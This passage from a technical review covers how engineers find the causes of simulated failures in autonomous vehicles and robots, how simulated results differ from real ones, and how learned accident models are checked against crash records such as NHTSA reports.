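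Engineers who cannot replay an incident have weaker evidence about its cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) uses only the recording of an incident, so it can rank possible causes but not test them by experiment. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) asks a language model to explain a simulated failure and treats the explanation as a hypothesis to check by running new scenarios. This check is sensible because the model may produce an overly convincing explanation by fitting it to the name of the fault it was given.

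### What a single change can miss

Identical simulation runs do not always end the same way. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one simulation 30 times and got varying results even without sensor noise, partly because computing times varied. In CARLA, according to Foster and colleagues, pedestrians move randomly even when the seed is the same. Suppose a scenario ends in a crash in 60% of identical runs. If an engineer removes a truck and the next run is safe, this is weak evidence that the truck contributed to the crashes, because 40% of runs are safe with the truck there. Five safe runs in a row would be better evidence, since they would happen only about 1% of the time if removing the truck made no difference.

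In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) combine repeated runs with a technique that cuts a long test down to the parts needed for the failure. They tried this method on a lift control system, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the discarded parts had added irrelevant randomness.

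Factors can also interact. In CARLA, extra pedestrians delay a car more when traffic is heavy. Foster and colleagues handle this with an equation of the form

*Y* = *aX* + *bZ* + *cXZ* + *d*,

where *Y* might be the journey time, *X* the number of pedestrians and *Z* the number of vehicles. One more pedestrian adds *a* + *cZ*. If *a* is 2 seconds and *c* is 0.5, that is 2 seconds on an empty road and 7 seconds among ten vehicles. An engineer who changed only the number of pedestrians would get one of these answers and might take it for a general one.

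A third difficulty arises when several causes are each sufficient on their own. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and either match would have burned it down. The forest still burns if one match is removed, so someone who tested the matches one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the fire.

Finally, a change may create a situation that could not exist, such as a snow-covered road with the grip of dry asphalt. It may also prevent the accident trivially, for example by keeping the car from moving at all, so ROCAS favours changes that leave the vehicles' earlier movements almost the same. The engineer can also substitute a different driver to separate faults in the software from spurious failures. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a collision as weak evidence against the software if a competent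 reference driver also collides.

### A causal network for robot failures

Rerunning explains one failure at a time, whereas a causal Bayesian network can explain many failures of the same task after a single round of simulation. It resembles the network Downes used, except that every arrow must run from a cause to its effect.

*Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) trained a causal Bayesian network on 20,000 simulated attempts to stack one cube on another. The program chose the sideways offsets, the drop height and the cubes' colours at random, so no hidden factor could influence both a setting and the outcome. Using statistical tests, the learning algorithm found that the offsets and height affected success and the colours did not.

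After a failure, a search program changes one value at a time until it reaches a combination with a predicted success rate above 80%. It then gives the difference between that combination and the failed attempt as the explanation. In one example, a cube dropped from a height of 5 cm and 1.5 cm off centre had a 58% chance of staying on. A lower drop raised this to 91%, so the explanation was that the drop was too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked, but the program tried the height first. This choice is as arbitrary as the decision tree's choice of fog, although here height and position are both real causes.

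The researchers then compared the network's predictions with 180 attempts by each of two real robots, without retraining it. The match between predicted and measured success rates was 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. A second network, trained on 800,000 simulated attempts to drop a ball into a container, scored 72%. If these scores are 100% minus the average gap, as their definition suggests, the predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Real cubes began to fall off at lower drop heights than simulated ones. The trials test causes because the researchers set the offsets and heights themselves. However, they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

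The ball task also showed two limits of learning causes from data. The algorithm found four links among the container's properties but not their directions, so the researchers drew the arrows by hand. They were also surprised that wider containers caught more balls but height showed no such trend. The simulator scaled each container as a whole, so a taller glass was always a wider one, and glasses tend to be taller than plates. Height therefore never varied independently of width and type, which is a milder form of the problem with fog and brakes.

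### Sufficient and necessary causes of a crash

When a crash has several causes, engineers can ask which parts of the scene are enough to produce it and which would have to be removed to prevent it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts with the first question. It applies actual causality, a formal theory of why a particular event happened rather than what usually happens, to a simulated car steered by a neural network on a track with obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash without the others, but no longer does if any obstacle in the set is removed. In 32 crashes with 6 to 15 obstacles, the typical explanation contained two or three.

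The result depends on what counts as the same crash. In one example, the car still crashed after the researchers removed an obstacle, but it hit a different one. Treating all crashes as the same would have explained the wrong event, while requiring an identical path would have made almost every change look important. They therefore treated crashes into the same obstacle as the same. They also excluded obstacles that the car had not yet observed.

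*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech et al., 2026) adds necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to cause this crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent it. Removing both 1 and 3 does, even though those two alone would not cause the crash. Developers can use the sufficient sets to reproduce the failure in new scenes and the necessary set to see how to avoid it.

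With 19 obstacles, and the one that the car hits left in place, there are 2¹⁸ possible sets to remove. The algorithm reduces the work in four steps:

1. It removes 50 random sets of obstacles and reruns the scene after each removal.
2. It gives each obstacle a responsibility of 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal prevented the crash.
3. It removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash disappears.
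4. It tests subsets of the removed obstacles to find the smallest one that is enough.

Yaacov and colleagues tested it on 1,500 crashes in two simulators, LiteRacer and the more demanding MetaDrive. On average, it needed between 5% and 78% fewer runs than trying sets in order of size, depending on the track and the number of obstacles.

They also compared the causal method with DeCaF, which learns a predictive model, a type of decision tree, from safe and failing runs and uses it to look for a safe scene nearby. Each method had 400 runs to find a safe scene as similar as possible to the crash. The causal method uses a third of its runs to identify the obstacles that matter and the rest to move only those. It made smaller changes than DeCaF in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. In LiteRacer, the causal method and random search both always found a safe scene, so avoiding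 the crash was easy there and the causal method's advantage was making smaller changes. In MetaDrive, it succeeded more often than DeCaF or random search.

This is good evidence that a few hundred runs can be better used to test causes than to fit a predictive model, at least for stationary obstacles. However, these tests do not identify the fault in the car. Even if someone removed obstacles 1 and 3 from the track, the developer would still have to find out why the network could not steer around them.

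### Accidents from harmless conditions

Many of the pathways these methods find combine conditions that are harmless separately. In one ROCAS case, Apollo collided with a car moving at 0.98 metres per second because it treated anything slower than 0.99 as stationary. The collision would not have happened if the car had been moving at 1.2 metres per second, or if the threshold had been 0.5.

Redundant sensors can hide such combinations. In a second illustrative model by Gansch and colleagues, one sensor performs worse on heavily hidden objects and the other in dense traffic. Compared with visible objects in light traffic, the first condition multiplies the system's miss rate by about 4 and the second by about 8. Together they multiply it by 32, almost three times the rate expected from adding the two separate increases.

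*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which obstacles 7, 8 and 9 alone were enough to make a car crash. Yet in the full scene, removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5 also prevented the crash. Some other obstacle must therefore have been able to divert the car to safety, but only when 0 or 5 was missing. Counting removals gives all five obstacles the same responsibility. The paper instead defines responsibility as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the smallest total displacement of obstacles found to prevent the crash. By this measure, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 scored between 0.55 and 0.90, and obstacles 0 and 5 scored below 0.4.

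A failure pathway can exist without any part breaking. In the car door lock that Innes, Ireland and colleagues analysed, the doors lock when the wheels turn, because the designers assumed that a moving car has turning wheels. The researchers used logic to find what would follow if that assumption were false, then produced the situation in CARLA by reducing the road's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.5 or less. The car skids without its wheels turning, so the doors unlock while it is still moving. The researchers chose the assumption and set up the skid by hand, so they demonstrated the pathway rather than discovered it, but they modelled the example on an accident involving a fly-by-wire aircraft.

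## Whether simulated failures occur on the real system

Rerunning a simulated crash with one factor changed can show what caused it in the simulator, but the real vehicle may behave differently. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, from missed failures, or "false confidence", where the system passes in simulation but fails in reality.

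### Where the errors come from

Errors can come from the simulator's physics and sensors, from the simulated behaviour of other people, or from the model that engineers fit to the results. Each source can produce false alarms and missed failures.

| Source of error | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and sensors | The simulated road has too little grip, so the car skids where a real one would stop | The simulated laser sensor has no noise, so the car always detects an obstacle that a real sensor sometimes misses |
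| Other road users or aircraft | Simulated pilots dive towards passing aircraft more often than real pilots do | Simulated drivers always obey traffic lights, so the software never meets one who does not |
| Learned model | A rule predicts a crash on every slippery road because all the training runs were fast | A surrogate model smooths over a small dangerous region between two safe training runs |

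Errors in a simulator can also cancel out. If simulated brakes are too strong and simulated drivers follow too closely, the crash rate may look realistic. An engineer who used that simulator to evaluate a new braking system would get wrong results.

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on its use. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but not perception. Shadows, reflections and materials are expensive to reproduce.

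Researchers seldom measure several of these errors together. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor accuracy, vehicle dynamics, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many had traced an error in the sensor data to a changed test result. A more realistic camera image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time.

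### Why missed failures are harder to detect

Engineers can check for a false alarm by repeating the simulated run on a test track. Missed failures are harder to find because they look like any other safe run in simulation, so engineers don't know which runs to repeat.

Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 scenarios and reports 100 failures, of which 40 are false alarms. Of the 9,900 scenarios it reports as safe, 1% (99) would fail on the real car. Engineers can identify all the false alarms by testing the 100 reported failures on a track. The missed failures outnumber the 60 real ones the simulator found, but engineers would need to test 299 randomly chosen scenarios from those reported as safe to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

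Engineers who repeat only the simulated failures on the track can therefore measure false alarms but not missed failures. To measure both, they also have to repeat a sample of the runs that were safe in simulation.

### Model cars and their virtual copies

Crashing full-size cars is expensive, so researchers often use small ones. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of the car and track. Three neural network designs steered the car using its camera images. The researchers altered these images with 19 effects, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. They ran one lap in each environment for every combination of network, effect and strength, which gave 285 pairs of laps.

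The car left the track in 69% of the simulated laps and 72% of the real ones. These totals are close, but the outcome was equally severe in only 58% of the pairs of simulated and real laps. It was worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The severity score reflected how early the car left the track and whether it recovered. In a further analysis of 86 disturbances that the car had coped with in simulation, 25 made the real car leave the track.

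The 36 pairs with adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead the network, showed the opposite pattern. The outcome was worse in simulation in 16 of these pairs and worse on the real car in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the adversarial changes. A simulator can therefore underestimate the effect of one type of disturbance and overestimate the effect of another.

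The simulator may not account for all of the mismatch. The researchers trained a separate network for each environment, so they were also comparing different networks. They ran only one lap per environment for each combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Without disturbances, the steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two environments, yet the cars followed different paths. Comparing only the network's output would have made the simulator look accurate. The researchers also measured each network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it and recording how much its steering varied. The 42 most uncertain of the 86 successful simulated laps included 21 of the 25 missed failures, while a random selection of 42 would have included about 12. Engineers can therefore use uncertainty in simulation to help choose which successful laps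 to repeat on the real system.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided one of these problems by using the same network in every environment. They tested two systems on a small car that had to avoid obstacles. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned from real driving in the first test room. The other located obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and planned a path around them.

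Besides full simulation and real driving, they tried two mixtures of them. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives around a room while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. Neither system failed on an easy course in any of the four set-ups. The numbers of failed runs in the harder tests were as follows.

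| Test | Real driving | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

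For the camera system, the simulator's errors were all false alarms on the harder course and all missed failures in the unfamiliar room, so multiplying the simulated failure rate by a single constant could not correct both.

To find out why the depth-sensor system failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, which suggests that perception caused the failures. But the samples are small. If the true failure rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would occur about 8% of the time.

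The simulated mechanics were also inaccurate. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% smaller than the real car's. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed this error but none of the camera system's five false alarms. In these tests, sensor errors mattered more than mechanical ones, perhaps because driving software can correct its steering as it goes but cannot avoid an obstacle it has not detected.

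Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test, but it needs a real car and a room and runs in real time, so engineers cannot use it for millions of runs. Both studies show how simulation can mislead, but they used small cars indoors without traffic, so their error rates do not apply to full-size cars on public roads. There is less evidence about aircraft. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving tests, briefly mentions that drones also behave differently in simulation and reality.

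### Learning from a few real runs

A few well-chosen real runs can correct a simulator. Parashar, Garg and colleagues tried this in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) with a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and a small racing car that follows a winding path. They varied the block's two starting coordinates in the arm task, and the path's width and the car's speed in the driving task.

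1. They simulated 900 evenly spaced conditions at several levels of noise and marked the region where the simulation predicted failure.
2. They made 10 real runs with the arm and 20 with the car, all from outside that region. They favoured conditions that would move the block widely or need sharp steering, because these were more likely to expose something the simulator had left out.
3. They fitted a Gaussian process to the simulated and real results. This model estimates the risk of an untried condition from the results of similar ones.
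4. They made ten more real runs with each machine, choosing conditions that the model considered safe and that were far from those already tried. They refitted the model after each run.

They then tested the predictions on 20 new real runs per machine. For the arm, a model trained only on simulation predicted one of nine failures, and the model with real data predicted eight. False alarms rose from one to two in the eleven safe runs. For the car, the share of failures predicted rose from 36% to 100% with real data, and neither model gave a false alarm.

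The causes were simple omissions. The simulator of the block did not include the arm, which cannot reach every position, and the car's simulator ignored the sideways slip of its tyres at high speed. Both omissions affect large, continuous regions of conditions, so a few real runs can reveal them. Nearly half of the arm's test runs failed, but if only 1% of conditions led to failure, 20 random runs would have an 18% chance of including a failure.

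Parashar and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a model trained only on the real runs, so how much the simulation contributed is unclear. Their result still supports running real tests in conditions that are safe in simulation, because any failures the simulator misses occur in those conditions.

### When simulators disagree

Engineers without a real vehicle sometimes check their results in a second simulator. They first have to separate real disagreement between the simulators from random variation between identical runs. According to Valle and colleagues, this variation can come from physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests changed outcome when repeated, depending on the definition of failure. The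 researchers excluded these tests from their data. Excluding them reduces noise in the dataset, but it may remove cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe driving, which a safety analysis needs most.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example of a test with different results in different simulators. One lane-keeping system drove along the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

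They then searched for roads that would make three such systems fail. With one simulator, on average 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. When they ran every road in two simulators and favoured those where the system failed in both, the share rose to 70%. The benefit depended heavily on the system. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, it was 99% for one system and 25% for another.

A failure that occurs in several simulators may still not occur on the real system. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies, so they may share errors. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect, but they did not test this on a physical car.

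Requiring simulators to agree reduces false alarms but risks missing more failures. If only one simulator reproduces the glare that blinds a camera, the resulting crash will appear only in that simulator, and the filter will discard it. Engineers should keep such cases for a physical test instead of treating them as simulator errors.

### Combining cheap and expensive simulators

Simulators also differ in how long they take to run. A detailed simulator calculates light, laser reflections and vehicle physics, while a simple one may give the driving software the exact position of every object. Engineers can save time by learning when a simple simulator gives the same result as a detailed one.

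*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a single simulator with 16 adjustable settings, such as the number of updates per second, the camera's view distance and whether objects cast shadows. The system under test used a camera and a laser sensor to decide when to brake. In each round, the program ran the same scenario twice, once with the simulator's recommended settings and once with settings that required less computation. The second group of settings succeeded if both runs had the same outcome and the second run took no more than a fixed share of the first run's time, for example 30%.

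The program had to try enough settings without wasting time on poor ones. For each option, such as two updates per second, it described the unknown success rate by a beta distribution with parameters

*α* = 1 + successes and *β* = 1 + failures.

An option with eight successes and two failures therefore has *α* = 9 and *β* = 3. Before each run, the program drew a random number from every option's distribution and used the option with the highest number. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours options that have done well but still tries those with few results, because their distributions are wide. The program used the same method to learn which scenarios were most likely to cause a failure.

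After 500 rounds with the 30% limit, the program found failures almost 18 times as fast as random testing with the slow settings. Choosing better scenarios raised the share of runs that found a failure from 17% to 74%, and each run took a quarter of the time, so the two changes each contributed a factor of about four. With a looser limit of 40%, runs took about as long as with the 30% limit, but the program was only nine times as fast as random testing, so the result is sensitive to the limit or to chance during training.

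With the learned settings, the simulation updated only twice a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel seven metres between updates. The high-fidelity simulator updated ten times a second. The lower rate may be adequate for predicting the high-fidelity simulator's result, but Schlichting and colleagues treat that simulator as the truth and did not compare it with a real vehicle. Their method also judges each setting separately, although simplifications that are harmless individually may be misleading in combination.

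Counting how often two simulators' results match can also hide missed failures, because a faster simulator that never produced a failure would still match the slower one on every safe scenario.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simulator that needs little compute and one that needs more, using two driving systems. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but both reported a failure in only 1.7%. The low-compute simulators detected at most a quarter of the failures that the high-compute ones found.

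They used these results to train a classifier that predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the program uses the faster simulator; otherwise it uses the slower one. Across three types of scenario, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slower simulator alone in the same search time, with 31% fewer runs of the slower simulator.

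Sorokin and colleagues' comparison with random choice suggests that the classifier was responsible for less than half of the gain they attribute to it. Using the classifier to choose between the simulators found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than choosing at random. If those percentages apply to the totals, random choice would have found almost 1.8 times as many failures for Autoware Mini as the compute-intensive simulator alone.

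The researchers also reran some of the scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator. In the slower one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario with Autoware Mini and 16% failed with FrenetiX. The method can therefore help find more failures in limited time, but engineers should not treat a pass in the faster simulator as evidence of safety. They also have to account for failures that the slower simulator misses, which this study could not measure.

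### What assessors ask for

Regulators must decide when simulated results can replace physical tests. According to the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which oversees international vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. The guidelines also say that developers should justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, also calls for assessing the credibility of simulation tools.

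Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure allows simulations in which the car perceives its surroundings perfectly. Such simulations are reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers, but they would miss perception failures like those of the depth-sensor system.

Checking the simulator also does not validate a surrogate model fitted to its results, so the surrogate needs to be compared with the simulator separately. Learned simulators need particular care because, although they may reproduce recorded traffic accurately, there is no recording of how other drivers would have responded if the car under test had left its recorded path.

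Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing how often each kind of disagreement occurs, with separate results for routine scenarios and those close to the pass mark. They also warn that a new version of the driving software, a different sensor or a simulator update can make earlier comparisons outdated. Developers have no established method for choosing which comparisons to repeat, so they propose experiments to measure how many missed failures a partial recheck would overlook.

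## How learned accident models are checked against incident records

Engineers have to compare a model's predictions with records of real accidents to learn whether it correctly predicts which accidents happen in traffic and how often. Repeating a simulated failure on a test track shows only whether that failure can happen on a real car. Most accident records exist for other purposes, such as enforcing the law or finding defects, and leave out much of the information the comparison needs.

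### What the records contain

*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) combines US police data with the SHRP 2 recordings from instrumented cars, because no single source covers everything from routine driving to fatal crashes. The first, second and fourth rows of the table use its figures.

| Record | Size | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police reports of fatal crashes | About 32,000 crashes a year | Codes for vehicles, manoeuvres, drivers, road and weather | No motion data |
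| US sample of all police-reported crashes | About 51,000, drawn from 6.1 million a year | The same codes, for all severities | No motion data, no unreported crashes |
| In-depth investigations (US and Germany) | 408 and 861 rear-end crashes in Wu and colleagues' generator | Speeds from the cars' own recorders, or reconstructions | Only crashes with a towed vehicle (US) or an injury (Germany) |
| SHRP 2 | About 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in 34.5 million miles | Continuous video, radar and motion data | Few severe crashes, human drivers only |
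| US federal reports on automated vehicles | 2,295 entries in Parashar and Fan's study | Company, vehicle, road, object hit, short narrative | No mileage, some fields censored |
| California reports on automated vehicles | 598 crashes up to June 2023 | Companies' own descriptions | One state, little motion data |

The federal reports are the main public source on crashes of driverless cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies that the agency names to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and either the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or the crash caused a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow or enough property damage. For driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road, companies need not report crashes that caused only property damage.

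NHTSA changed its crash-reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. They have to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if property damage exceeds a threshold, and usually only one company has to report each crash. A drop in reported minor crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new rules rather than fewer crashes. The files under the new rules ran to 15 May 2026 when NHTSA described them.

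Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. An engineer checking a model of a particular system would most want these fields. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn about deaths in such crashes from the redacted records.

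In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) fitted boosted decision trees to California's crash reports to find which factors affect the severity of a crash. Such a model can estimate how severe a crash will be if one happens, but not how likely a crash is, because the reports contain no trips that ended safely.

In aviation, official investigators study serious accidents using flight recorders, which store the aircraft's motion up to the impact. Pilots and controllers report lesser events confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. These reports help identify hazards, but they cannot be used to calculate an incident rate because reporting is voluntary, and the number of reports depends on how willing people are to submit them.

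### Crashes that never reach a database

According to Li and colleagues, 30% to 40% of minor crashes are not reported to the police, so police records understate the total number of crashes and overstate the share that are serious. If police record 100 crashes in a town, 30 serious and 70 minor, the true total is between 130 and 147, and 20% to 23% of crashes are serious rather than 30%. Compared with these records, a perfect simulator would appear to produce too many crashes and too large a share of minor ones.

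Automated cars have the opposite problem, because companies report bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, studied reports from September 2014 to March 2017. The automated cars crashed once every 42,017 miles, about 12 times as often as conventional cars, which crashed about once every 500,000 miles. But in 60% of the cases, the relative speed was below 10 miles per hour.

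A stricter definition of a crash reverses the result. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) cites a study of Google's cars in Mountain View from 2009 to 2015 that counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Google's cars had 2.19 of these crashes per million miles, 64% fewer than the 6.06 for human drivers. The two studies cover different fleets and years, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from what each counted as a crash. Anyone comparing a simulator with incident records has to apply the same cut-off to both, for instance by discarding simulated impacts too minor to report.

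Some crashes involving driver-assistance systems are also missing from the records because many cars with these systems are privately owned and cannot send data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

### The missing seconds before impact

Even a complete list of crashes would rarely show how each one developed, because police arrive afterwards and reconstruct events from the scene and interviews. Ali and colleagues note that the resulting records have no time series of speeds or paths.

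The federal reports have a similar gap, although the cars record a great deal. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a narrative from September 2026. A Waymo car had stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane in Atlanta when another car moved into the lane behind it and hit it. A passenger in the Waymo car alleged a moderate injury. The published narrative omits the day, the street names, and the other car's speed and braking. An engineer could build hundreds of different simulations that fit this description and could not tell which was closest to what happened.

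Engineers can use such records to check a model's crash types and perhaps its crash locations, but not the behaviour that leads up to a crash. To check that behaviour, they depend on SHRP 2 and the in-depth investigations, which describe human drivers.

### Four checks of increasing strength

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces the same kinds of accident as the records | The simulator contains the necessary mechanisms | How often each kind happens |
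| The shares of each kind match | The mix of accidents is realistic | The total number, and details such as impact speed |
| The accident rates match | The total risk is right for that fleet and period | Whether errors cancel out, and whether the match holds elsewhere |
| The model predicts accidents recorded after it was built | Nobody fitted the model to the answers | Whether the predicted conditions are causes, and whether the next software version behaves the same way |

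A few recorded crashes are enough for the weakest check, which is whether a learned model produces the same kinds of crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's driving software after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists three patterns. The cars moved into the path of other vehicles when changing lanes, failed to slow down for slow or stationary vehicles, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without leaving a safe distance. An engineer with a model of that software could check whether the model produces all three patterns.

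The check is easy to pass, however, because a simulator that produces every conceivable collision will include the recorded ones. Engineers should also look at simulated accidents that are missing from the records, but absence from a short record is only weak evidence that a kind of accident doesn't happen. A kind that makes up 5% of all accidents has a 44% chance of being absent from a record of 16 crashes.

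### Working backwards from the Cruise crash

Another way to apply this check is to ask whether a given simulator could have produced a particular well-documented accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

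Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. It told NHTSA that its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which made the car pull out of traffic instead of remaining in place. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs but the software had not tracked them.

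To reproduce this sequence, a simulator would have needed

1. other road users who can collide with each other, and not only with the car under test,
2. a pedestrian whose body moves realistically after an impact and can end up under a car,
3. simulated cameras and laser sensors that show a person only partly visible at very close range,
4. the car's collision-detection software, with realistic signals from an impact,
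5. a run that continues after the first collision, and
6. an outcome measure that distinguishes a car that stays still from one that drives on.

Many test set-ups lack several of these. In the Michigan assessment of Autoware, Liu and colleagues reset the simulation whenever the car crashed, so a run would have ended just before the dragging began. They also gave the software the true position of every object, so the perception failure could not occur. A model trained on rows labelled "accident" or "no accident" would treat the stop and the dragging as the same outcome.

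A more complete simulator might still never generate the sequence. The Michigan method makes a manoeuvre more frequent only if it could lead to a collision between another vehicle and the car under test. A driver about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane may pose no threat of colliding with that car, so the sampler would leave the event at its extremely low natural frequency.

An engineer could simulate the second half of the accident more easily by starting a run with a person already under the car. The York method's guide words might suggest this, because an engineer applying them to the collision detector's signal would ask what the car does if the signal is missing, late or in conflict with other information. The engineer would first have to include the detector in the model, and its behaviour after a crash is easy to overlook in software designed to avoid crashes.

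### Comparing shares

Crash shares depend on which record supplies them. Ali and colleagues looked for turns at intersections in four sets of data.

| Record | Share involving a turn at an intersection |
|---|---|
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 13.3% |
| Vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes | 27.3% |
| SHRP 2 crashes | 19.4% |
| SHRP 2 near-crashes | 12.7% |

A simulator in which 13% of crashes involve a turn would match fatal crashes well but have only half the share found in non-fatal ones. Engineers therefore have to decide what severity of crash they are modelling before they compare the simulator with incident records. The share of turns is also low among near-crashes, so near misses may be a poor guide to the mix of crashes.

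Anyone checking a model against incident records also has to check whether the automated system was driving. Abdel-Aty and Ding found 252 rear-end crashes in which a conventional car hit one equipped with an automated driving system, and 67 in which the equipped car hit a conventional one. The automated system was driving in only 64% of the first group and 28% of the second. That leaves about 161 crashes in the first group and 19 in the second, a ratio of more than eight to one. With all the crashes included, the ratio is just under four to one.

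Shares of crashes can also mislead when people read them as risks. For their main result, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human drivers at similar places and times. They report that accidents at dawn or dusk are 5.25 times as likely for automated vehicles as for human drivers, and accidents while turning almost twice as likely. However, both groups contain only crashes, so the ratios compare the mix of crashes, not the chance of having one.

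Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them at dusk. Software drives the same distance and has 20 crashes, also with five at dusk. The software is as safe as the human drivers at dusk and much safer the rest of the time. But the odds that a crash happened at dusk are 5 to 15 for the software and 5 to 95 for the human drivers, which gives an odds ratio of 6.3. The published ratio of 5.25 could arise in the same way.

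There are other reasons to treat that figure with caution. Abdel-Aty and Ding controlled for the time of day, which leaves little difference in daylight to compare. In their full dataset, which includes vehicles with driver assistance, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human drivers'.

### Do most crashes happen in unremarkable conditions?

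In the Michigan assessment, Liu and colleagues cite the same study for their claim that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes occur with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They use this to argue that testers should examine basic driving skills as well as rare, extreme cases.

The claim can be reconstructed from Abdel-Aty and Ding's article, which reports that about 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at roadworks or near an earlier incident, such as a broken-down vehicle, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. If no crash falls into both categories, 93.2% fall into neither.

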